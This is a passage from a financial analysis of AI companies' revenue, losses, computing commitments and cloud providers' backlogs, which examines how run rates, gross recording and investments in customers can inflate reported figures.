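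### How a run rate misleads

A run rate multiplies recent revenue up to a year:

Run rate = revenue in the period × number of such periods in a year

Amazon reported a run rate of $184 billion for AWS in the third quarter of 2026, which is that quarter's sales of $46.0 billion times four. In the 12 months to September, AWS sold about $161 billion. The run rate was 14% higher because sales had grown during the year.

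The gap widens with faster growth. For example, a company whose sales rise 10% a month would go from $1.0 million in January to $2.9 million in December.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the past year | 21.4 |
| Run rate in December | 34.2 |
| Next year's revenue if sales keep growing 10% a month | 67.1 |
| Next year's revenue if sales stay at December's level | 34.2 |
| The same, but a customer that paid 40% of December's sales leaves | 20.5 |

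The run rate is 60% higher than the past year's revenue. It would be 11% higher if revenue grew 2% a month, and 125% higher if revenue grew 20% a month. As a forecast of next year's revenue, the run rate is about half the actual figure if growth continues, but two-thirds too high if the large customer leaves.

### Anthropic's run rate and reported revenue

Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who relied on an unnamed source to describe how Anthropic calculates its run rate. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. Every 28-day period contains four weekends, so the calendar doesn't distort the result, but one unusually busy month still inflates the whole figure.

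The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering is the most formal source for its actual revenue. Annual revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Quarterly revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. The amended prospectus included third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

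The next table compares these results with four run rates. The first two come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the third from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Run rate, $ billion | Revenue in the last four complete quarters | Revenue in the current quarter × 4 |
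|---|---|---|---|
| February | 14 | 4.6 | 18.9 |
| May | 47 | 8.9 | 46.2 |
| August | More than 65 | 19.7 | 67.8 |
| October | 81 | 35.3 | Not yet reported |

The run rates agree fairly well with the quarterly accounts, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have inflated them. However, anyone who took them for a year's revenue would have overestimated that revenue by a factor of two to five. The early run rates were much too low as forecasts. In the six months from April to September, Anthropic's revenue was $28.5 billion, twice its February run rate.

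Growth has slowed, so the October figure isn't necessarily too low as well. Revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters, or about 35% a month, and 47% between the second and third, or about 14% a month. The October run rate implies growth of roughly 9% a month since the middle of the third quarter.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) showed how much a revenue forecast depends on the growth rate. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, next year's revenue will be about $82 billion, almost the same as the October run rate. At the slowest of eight growth rates the newsletter measured from the prospectus, it will be $193 billion.

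Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%.

### Gross and net recording

Many customers buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the payment. If the developer controls the service until the customer receives it, the developer records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, which is called gross recording. If the cloud company is the real seller, the developer records as revenue only the amount it receives, which is called net recording.

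Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $25, and the developer spends $45 on computing.

| $ | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 75 |
| Cloud company's share | 25 | |
| Computing | 45 | 45 |
| Profit | 30 | 30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 40% |

The developer earns the same $30 either way. Gross recording makes it look larger, and net recording makes it look more profitable.

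*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms from the prospectus that Anthropic records sales through cloud partners gross. Anthropic lists the partners' share under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI records only its own share, about 20%. On a $100 sale through a cloud partner, Anthropic therefore reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports $20. Futurum Group considers both methods defensible.

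The choice matters because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, came through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept a quarter of that, net recording would reduce Anthropic's total revenue from $16.3 billion to $14.3 billion. If Anthropic recorded only 20% of these sales, as OpenAI does, its total would be $10.0 billion. The comparison would then be unfair to Anthropic instead of OpenAI, because Anthropic probably keeps a larger share of each sale.

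Axios reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by run rate. Part of that lead could come from how Anthropic records sales. To check this, a reader would need to know how much customers spend on OpenAI's models through cloud companies, including the part OpenAI doesn't record.

Adding up several suppliers' revenue can also count the same money twice. If Microsoft sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and pays OpenAI $20 of that, the two companies together report $120 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100.

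### Losses and margins

OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but confidentially, according to PitchBook (2026). The best available source for its results is an audited 2025 statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The OpenAI figures below are from that statement, as Cape Fear Advisors relayed them. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 operating loss comes from Deutscher (2026), *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*.

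| $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 60.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | ≈8 | 42.0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 23.3 |

In 2025, each company's operating loss was larger than its revenue. Anthropic then nearly broke even, and made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

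Anthropic's net loss nevertheless grew because the company's value rose. It had borrowed through convertible notes, such as those it sold to Amazon. If a $1 billion note entitles its holder to shares now worth $5 billion, Anthropic records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nothing extra. Charges on these notes and similar financing came to $34 billion in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). They were $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and $21.9 billion in the third quarter.

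The rise in value therefore led to record profits at Amazon and Alphabet and record losses at Anthropic. An analyst who removes these gains from the investors' results should also remove the corresponding losses from Anthropic's. These losses end when the notes convert to shares.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half. He is right to dismiss the $80.7 billion loss, but positive cash flow is weak evidence of profit. In the same six months, Anthropic paid its employees $2.2 billion in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders but doesn't reduce cash flow.

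The company's own adjusted operating margin has the same weakness. It was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second, but it excludes share-based pay and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding only the donation charge turns the third-quarter loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Even that figure overstates recurring profit if Anthropic keeps matching donations every year.

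Anthropic's third-quarter loss was mainly due to computing costs. The company spent $5.0 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If that capacity had cost a third less, for example, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

Investors would most like to know Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. A company with a high gross margin can become profitable by growing, because it earns something on every extra sale, while a company with a negative one loses more as it grows.

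Anthropic's computing costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns that these figures don't give a gross margin, because they include computing for purposes other than answering customers' requests, such as training new models. But they do show that after paying for the computing that served customers, Anthropic had at least 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and at least 42% in the third, before other direct costs.

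Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks low, unless one counts the cloud companies' share of each sale as a direct cost. PitchBook also calculated that a gross margin below 35% would cut its estimate of Anthropic's fair value by at least 70%.

By this report's test of a real boom, Anthropic's operating result is more encouraging than its net loss. In the first nine months of 2026 its customers paid $33.2 billion, which covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research. But those costs include computing at the prices suppliers charge, and the suppliers may not be earning enough to justify what they spent on data centres. Some of Anthropic's customers may also be start-ups spending investors' money.

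### Customers who stay and customers who leave

At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year. More than 1,900 had exceeded $1 million, and about 250 had exceeded $10 million. A supplier with so many large customers is less exposed to losing any one of them, but the counts don't show how much the largest pay. The 250 could include a customer that paid $11 million and another that paid $3 billion. US rules require a company to disclose customers that account for more than 10% of its revenue, as Augment points out. For Anthropic, that would be about $3.5 billion a year.

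Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure follows a fixed group of customers:

Net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago

On average, existing customers were paying nine times as much as a year before. If the figure covers all customers and compares third quarters, they accounted for about $12.4 billion of the quarter's $17.0 billion, and customers who had joined in the year between paid the rest. Most of the growth would then have come from customers who had already tried the product and chose to use much more of it, which is better evidence of demand than growth from first-time buyers.

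The measure hides departures, though. Suppose ten customers paid $1 million each last year. Four have left and the other six now pay $15 million each. Net revenue retention is 900%, although 40% of the customers have gone. It also can't stay this high for long, because customers rarely increase their spending this much two years in a row.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has contracted for computing years ahead. Long contracts would reduce the computing costs that caused its third-quarter loss, but Anthropic would still owe the money if its customers left.

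### What counts as backlog

A cloud company's backlog includes only what customers have committed to pay. If a customer commits to spend at least $10 billion over five years but expects to spend $20 billion, only the $10 billion counts. A company may leave out contracts of a year or less, and it leaves out the part of a longer contract that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period. A supplier whose customer could leave on those terms would generally count about three months of revenue in its backlog, even if the contract ran for years.

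Backlog is therefore a stricter measure than the totals in press releases, which can include optional purchases, but it doesn't show how profitable the sales will be. A cloud company that has fixed its prices for eight years will earn less if electricity or memory chips become more expensive.

The length of the contracts matters as much as the total. A $100 billion backlog brings in an average of $50 billion a year over two years, but only $10 billion a year over ten. Signing one very long contract can therefore increase backlog sharply while hardly changing next year's revenue. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that its contracts had about two and a half years left on average and that it would earn roughly a quarter of its backlog within twelve months.

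### How much OpenAI and Anthropic owe

Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion in September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. This covers all its business contracts, including those for office software. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, more than twice its level a year earlier (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). The figures for Google Cloud and Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing, are from late 2025 and have probably changed a lot.

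| Company | Backlog, $ billion | Date | Commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | September 2026 | OpenAI: about 45% in December 2025, when the total was $625 billion |
| AWS | 578 | September 2026 | OpenAI: $100 billion added in early 2026. Anthropic: at least $110 billion |
| Google Cloud | 240 | December 2025 | Anthropic: $121.3 billion by November 2026 |
| Oracle | 523 | November 2025 | OpenAI: about $300 billion |

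Microsoft itself published the 45% share. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Oracle had a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, which would be more than half of Oracle's backlog at the time. Anthropic's commitment to Google can't be stated as a share of the older Google Cloud total, because much of the commitment may have come after that total.

Amazon's managers described the AWS backlog as diversified. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 36% of it if it includes the full value of both commitments in the table. The share could be lower, because the two developers have already spent some of the committed money, or higher, because OpenAI had an earlier contract and signed another agreement in the third quarter.

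These two customers account for a larger share of AWS's backlog than of its yearly sales. OpenAI's $100 billion commitment covers eight years, and Anthropic has until April 2036 to spend its $110 billion. Together, the commitments average roughly $24 billion a year, about 13% of AWS's current run rate. Other customers mostly sign shorter contracts or pay as they go, so they make up less of the backlog than of sales.

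### When a customer can't pay

A company can include a contract in its backlog only if it considers payment probable when the contract starts. If the customer later runs out of money, the backlog shrinks, but most of the damage doesn't immediately appear in the accounts.

Suppose a cloud company signs a six-year contract worth $10 billion a year and buys $40 billion of servers to fulfil it. After two years, the customer fails with $1 billion of bills unpaid. The cloud company records a $1 billion loss on those bills. The remaining $40 billion of backlog disappears without a loss on the income statement, because the company never recorded it as revenue.

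The servers still depreciate by $6.7 billion a year. If new customers pay 30% less, yearly revenue falls from $10 billion to $7 billion, and profit before electricity and other costs falls by about 90%, from $3.3 billion to $0.3 billion.

If computing is still scarce, the company may find new customers at the old price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it. A transcript also shows that short-term capacity on AWS's older Trainium chips was selling at a premium. But a large AI developer, like the tenants whose rent Alphabet guarantees, is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak.

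OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion of Microsoft's backlog in December 2025. With the Oracle contract and the addition at AWS, its commitments total around $680 billion, about 50 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI has grown since then and can spread the payments over many years, but it can't meet them without much higher sales or much more money from investors.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, which is more than its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. If computing continues to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need average revenue of about $183 billion a year over that period to support the commitments.

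Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Together these sums would cover about two years of the commitments at the average rate, even if customers paid nothing. After that, Anthropic would need money from customers or new investors to pay its suppliers.

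## Sales to companies in which the seller holds a stake

After an analyst removes the gains on stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic from a cloud company's profit, the remainder still includes whatever the company earned by selling computing to those developers. If a developer paid with money the cloud company had invested in it, the investment also raised the cloud company's operating income.

### A $10 billion investment in three financial statements

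Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computing within a year. To supply the computing, the cloud company spends $2 billion on electricity and staff and records $4 billion of depreciation on servers it already owned. Other investors then buy shares in the developer at twice the price the cloud company paid. The tax rate is 20%, and tax on the cloud company's gain is not yet due.

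| $ billion | Buys the stake | Sells the computing | New funding round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income statement** | | | | |
| Revenue | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Operating income | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other income | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax | 0 | −0.8 | −2 | −2.8 |
| Net income | 0 | 3.2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| **Change in balance sheet** | | | | |
| Cash | −10 | +7.2 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Stake in developer | +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
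| Servers | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Deferred tax liability | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Shareholders' equity | 0 | +3.2 | +8 | +11.2 |
| **Cash flow statement** | | | | |
| Cash from operations | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Free cash flow | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Purchase of investments | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The company reports net income of $11.2 billion and free cash flow of $7.2 billion, but its cash has fallen by $2.8 billion. Free cash flow includes the developer's payment but excludes the investment that funded it, because buying shares is not capital expenditure.

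Without the investment gain, net income is $3.2 billion, which still looks like profit from an ordinary sale. In substance, the company exchanged computing that cost it $6 billion for shares, so whether the deal was good depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

If the developer fails a year later, the cloud company writes off the $20 billion stake, which lowers net income by $16 billion after tax. Over the two years, the company has lost $4.8 billion on the deal. An analyst who consistently excludes investment gains and losses would still record a profit of $3.2 billion. Excluding both is normally right, but here the excluded loss is part of the cost of making the sale.

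Accounting rules offer some protection by requiring a seller that overpays for a customer's shares to deduct the excess from revenue. But if unrelated investors pay the same price in the same funding round, there is usually nothing to deduct.

### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

Microsoft publishes the clearest figures. Its filing for the quarter to September 2026 shows $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about 11% of the company's total and more than Xbox brought in, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the previous financial year, and OpenAI's unpaid bills rose from $6.0 billion in June to $7.2 billion in September.

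The rise in unpaid bills suggests that OpenAI paid Microsoft about $8.8 billion in cash during the quarter. OpenAI still owed $7.2 billion, equal to about 66 days of sales, which isn't alarming for a large business customer. But that debt is credit from Microsoft, which would lose some or all of it if OpenAI failed.

OpenAI accounts for a larger share of Microsoft's revenue growth than of its revenue. Microsoft's revenue rose 19%, or about $14.7 billion. Sales to OpenAI averaged $6.0 billion a quarter in the previous financial year and were presumably lower at the start of that year, so they contributed at least $4 billion of the increase. Excluding sales to OpenAI, Microsoft's revenue grew by no more than about 15%.

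The effect on operating income is harder to estimate because Microsoft does not publish its profit on these sales. At a 20% margin, the sales would have contributed $2 billion of the quarter's $45.9 billion in operating income. At Microsoft's overall margin of about 50%, they would have contributed $5 billion.

OpenAI also seems to account for most of Microsoft's AI revenue. According to 杨, in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, Bloomberg estimated that revenue at about $34 billion for the year to June 2026, which would put OpenAI's share at about 70%. Bloomberg extrapolated from a run rate and a growth rate that Microsoft gave for the March quarter, so the share is uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, Microsoft's other customers together bought about $10 billion of its AI products and services that year.

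The $24.1 billion combines payments for computing with a share of OpenAI's own revenue. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said he would view the business more favourably if more of the money came from services. That makes sense for judging Microsoft as a supplier. But the revenue share may be better evidence of demand for AI, because OpenAI owes it only when its own customers pay, whereas it can buy computing with investors' money.

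Microsoft's adjusted (non-GAAP) profit includes revenue from its sales to OpenAI but excludes its share of OpenAI's losses, which include the cost of OpenAI's computing. If an extra $100 spent on Azure increases OpenAI's loss by $100, Microsoft records $100 of revenue and, with a 27% stake, a $27 loss in other income. Adjusted profit excludes that $27 loss.

In the year to June 2026, the dilution gain hid this effect in the GAAP figures as well, leaving Microsoft with net gains of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments.

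### Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google

Amazon and Alphabet don't publish equivalent figures. Their filings include Anthropic's purchases only within larger totals, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out. Readers can still use Anthropic's own figures to set an upper limit on those purchases.

Anthropic's computing costs were about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the quarter, it had about $6.1 billion left for all other suppliers. If AWS had received all of that, Anthropic would have accounted for 13% of AWS's sales. The true share is lower, because Anthropic also rents from Google and Microsoft.

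The cloud companies' share of marketplace sales depends on Anthropic too, but that money comes from the users of its models.

These relationships will probably grow. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Google also has an option to invest another $10 billion in Anthropic.

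For now, the investment gains are far larger than the sales. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to its filing, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That was more than five times what Anthropic spent on computing from all suppliers in the first half of the year. Excluding investment gains therefore removes most, but not all, of Anthropic's effect on Amazon's profit.

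### Nvidia's deals with its customers

Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, and in companies that rent computing from those buyers. Its largest deals include:

- **OpenAI:** In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In early 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead.
- **Anthropic:** In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing that runs on Nvidia chips.
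- **CoreWeave:** Besides owning shares, Nvidia has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others until April 2032. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

Some of the money a seller invests can return to it indirectly, through another company. Nvidia held nearly 123 million shares in SpaceX in June 2026, according to 凤凰网. SpaceX buys Nvidia chips for its Colossus data centres and rents capacity there to Anthropic, in which Nvidia also invests. A reader who looked only for direct sales from Nvidia to Anthropic would miss this connection.

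Nvidia doesn't report how much revenue comes from companies in which it has invested, but its spending on shares gives a rough idea of the scale. In the six months to July 2026 it bought $42.4 billion of shares, equal to about 36% of its operating income of $117.2 billion and a smaller percentage of its revenue, which must have been higher. Some of the money went to companies that are not important customers.

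However, a dollar of investment can lead to more than a dollar of sales. If Nvidia puts $2 billion into a young cloud company, lenders may lend it another $8 billion, and the company can then order $10 billion of chips. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity can have a similar effect without any upfront payment, since it reassures lenders that the data centre will have income.

Nvidia records the full $10 billion as revenue when it delivers the chips. A cloud company that rents computing to a developer records revenue only as it supplies the service, so that revenue stops soon after the developer stops paying.

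### The charge of circular revenue

When a company sells to a business in which it holds a stake, critics call the revenue circular because the seller's own money can come back to it as sales. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* argues that Microsoft finances part of its AI revenue in this way. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs told the Financial Times that investors had begun asking about circular revenue at technology companies several years earlier.

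Microsoft's recent revenue from OpenAI doesn't fit the simplest version of this charge. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion into OpenAI, according to CentrumXP, only about $0.3 billion more than nine months earlier. Its revenue from OpenAI in the year to June was twice the total it had paid in.

Amazon's new investment in Anthropic was much larger relative to its sales to the company. Amazon made about $10 billion of its $18 billion investment in 2026, while Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of that year was about $9.0 billion. At first sight, Amazon's sales to Anthropic look more circular than Microsoft's to OpenAI.

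The usual reply is that the developer resells the computing. Anthropic, for example, rents servers, runs its models on them and charges customers for the results. By this argument, if Anthropic sells those results at a profit, the cloud provider's sales to Anthropic are sound even if the provider owns part of the company.

A shortage of computing capacity also weakens the case that cloud companies invest to create sales. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that revenue could have been higher with more capacity, CIO Dive reported. A seller with too few servers has little reason to pay someone to use them. But OpenAI's purchases contribute to the shortage, so if investors fund those purchases, the shortage is not independent evidence of demand from paying customers.

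Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella also told investors on the same call that depending on a narrow source of demand was "not a long-term business we want to be in".

### Who pays the developer's computing bill

The reply about resale holds only if the developer's customers pay enough. A reader can test this by calculating how much of the computing bill their payments cover:

Customers' share = (revenue − operating costs other than computing) ÷ computing bill

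Investors' money, either newly raised or saved from earlier funding rounds, covers the rest of the computing bill. The share customers cover can't be below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a developer's customers pay it $60 million, its staff and other costs come to $20 million, and its computing bill is $100 million. The developer has $40 million of customers' money left after its other costs, so customers cover 40% of the computing bill and investors cover 60%.

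This formula assumes that customers' money pays for everything else first. If it paid for computing first, customers would cover 60% of the bill. Money from different sources mixes in one bank account, so neither answer is uniquely correct, and it is best to calculate both.

Anthropic's filing has the figures for both calculations for 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

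| Anthropic | Revenue, $ billion | Computing bill, $ billion | Customers' share if computing comes last | Customers' share if computing comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | | About twice revenue | Below 50% | ≈50% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | ≈9.0 | ≈92% | 100% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | ≈9.9 | ≈94% | 100% |

Even the stricter figures for 2026 somewhat understate what customers' cash could cover, because Anthropic's costs include shares it gave employees. Without the $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half, customers would have covered all of Anthropic's costs for that period. Anthropic also records cloud sales gross, as Futurum Group described, but this doesn't affect the stricter figures because the cloud companies' portion counts as both revenue and a cost.

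A simpler version of the test compares OpenAI's revenue with all its operating costs. In 2025 its revenue was $13.1 billion and its costs were $34.0 billion, so customers' payments covered about 39% of its costs. If those payments had gone first to costs other than computing, they would have covered less than 39% of the computing bill, and none of it if the bill was below $20.9 billion.

In judging whether the boom is real, whether a customer pays from its own revenue or from investors' money matters more than whether the seller is one of those investors. Amazon invested far more new money in its customer Anthropic than Microsoft did in OpenAI, but by 2026 Anthropic's revenue could cover nearly all its computing costs. OpenAI received almost no new money from Microsoft and relied heavily on other investors, such as SoftBank.

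If OpenAI's 39% applies to Microsoft's $24.1 billion, roughly $9.4 billion would have come from OpenAI's customers and $14.7 billion from investors. Customers' true share was probably higher, because the 39% is for a calendar year, the $24.1 billion is for a later financial year, and OpenAI has grown since.

OpenAI's more recent finances are uncertain. Anthropic overtook it in August with annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, which suggests that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was no more than about $16 billion. The $10 billion it owed Microsoft for the September quarter would have taken at least 60% of its revenue, before it paid its staff or other computing suppliers.

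Developers use some of their computing to train models that they will sell later, and it is normal for investors to pay for that in advance. So a developer isn't necessarily wasting computing if its customers cover only a small share of the cost. The trend in that share is more informative. If sales keep growing but the share doesn't rise, the developer is probably selling below cost or spending ever more on training.

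The share can also fall quickly, because much of the computing bill is fixed. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower with the same costs, customers' share would have fallen from 94% to about 42%. In practice, some costs would have fallen too, including the cloud companies' share of sales. According to Zinner, the prospectus attributes the improvement in Anthropic's computing costs to revenue growing faster than the capacity it had booked. If revenue fell, computing costs would take up a larger share of it.

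### Lucent, Nortel and loans to customers around 2000

Critics of circular revenue often compare it with lending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers money to buy their equipment. By September 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised about $3 billion. Customers of both companies had drawn only part of the money.

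Many of these customers were young telephone and internet companies building networks before they had enough subscribers to pay for them. When investors stopped funding them in 2000 and 2001, many went bankrupt. Lucent recorded charges of about $3.5 billion for customers' unpaid bills and loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, and Nortel recorded well over $1 billion in 2001.

A supplier that controls a customer's funding can distort its own sales by influencing when the customer buys as well as how much. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to its customer Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and a US court later found that Lucent had made it buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could report more revenue.

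Lost sales did Lucent far more damage than bad loans. Yearly revenue from the businesses it kept fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002. Its customers had raised most of their money from shareholders and bondholders, and they stopped buying when that money ran out. OpenAI's suppliers face a similar risk, even though most of OpenAI's funding has come from investors other than those suppliers.

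The comparison is weaker in other ways. Much of the fibre that telephone companies laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years, whereas the cloud companies were still short of computing capacity in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet earn large profits from other businesses, while Lucent was short of cash when its customers failed. Anthropic's customers already pay for most of its computing, but few of the young telephone companies earned enough from customers to cover most of the cost of their networks.

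If a developer fails, a cloud company still has its servers, whereas Lucent had already delivered its equipment and could at best recover it second-hand. Nvidia's position is closer to Lucent's, because it delivers chips to its customers and has promised to support some of them if demand is weak. The main difference is that Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers instead of lending to them. A customer doesn't have to repay money it raised by selling shares, so it is less likely to go bankrupt, but Nvidia has no right to get that money back.

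Shares and loans also affect the accounts differently when a customer fails. Lucent's bad loans reduced its operating income, which had also included the profit on its sales. If Nvidia or a cloud company loses money on shares in a customer, the loss goes into other income, so an investor who looks only at operating income would see the profit on past sales to that customer but not the loss on the investment that helped pay for them.

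## What customers' spending and use show

A company's total operating income is a poor measure of demand for AI, because much of it may come from advertising, shops or office software. Large companies also report revenue and profit for their main divisions, called segments. Amazon and Alphabet each have a cloud segment, and Morningstar's *Alphabet Earnings* treats Google Cloud as the clearest signal of booming spending on AI. Counts of use, chip rents and surveys can show more directly what customers do, but many leave out what customers pay.

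### Cloud revenue and profit in the third quarter of 2026

| Quarter to September 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Growth | Operating income, $ billion | A year earlier | Operating margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 3.6 | 36% | 24% |
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 11.4 | 39% | ≈35% |
| Azure | Not given | 48% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

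Google Cloud and AWS each turned almost half of their extra revenue into operating income. This counts against the idea that they win customers by selling computing below cost, although depreciation does not yet fully reflect their spending.

Azure is harder to judge because Microsoft gave its growth rate but not its revenue. Azure belongs to a larger group, Agents and Infra, which also sells Microsoft 365, the company's office software. The group's revenue was $76.8 billion and grew 25%, about half as fast as Azure's.

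Cloud segments also sell much besides AI. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists databases, cybersecurity and the Workspace email and document software under Google Cloud. A company that moves its payroll records to Google's servers adds to the segment's revenue even if it never uses an AI model. AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that customers who build AI agents also buy ordinary storage and databases for them.

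An acquisition can also raise growth. Alphabet completed its purchase of the security company Wiz in March 2026, so Google Cloud's latest quarter includes Wiz's sales, while the same quarter a year earlier does not (Alphabet, 2026). In May, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet expected Wiz to reduce Google Cloud's margin by at most a few percentage points for the rest of the year.

Google Cloud's revenue also includes sales of TPU systems, which customers install in their own data centres. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth, but Alphabet did not give an amount. If they had come to $3 billion, for example, the rest of the segment would have grown 83%. Kurian said growth was still very strong without the TPU sales.

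A customer who rents computing pays for it month by month, while one who buys a system pays for years of computing at once. Alphabet expects system sales to rise sharply in 2027, so Google Cloud's growth will become a less direct measure of how much computing customers use. Some of the systems will go to Crux AI, Alphabet's joint venture with Blackstone. Rijo found in the quarterly filing that Alphabet's revenue backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI.

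### How companies divide costs between segments

Google uses the same data centres for its cloud customers, its search engine and YouTube, so it has to decide how to divide their cost among its segments. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion a year to run and cloud customers pay $9 billion to use it. If Google assigns 60% of the cost to the cloud segment, the segment's reported profit is $3 billion. If it assigns 50%, the segment's reported profit is $4 billion, a third higher, although the company as a whole earns the same.

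Alphabet also reports the cost of developing its general AI models outside its segments, under "Alphabet-level activities", along with certain legal costs, philanthropy and shared administration.

| Alphabet, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's operating income | 1.7 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| Cost of Alphabet-level activities | 9.2 | 10.5 | 16.8 |

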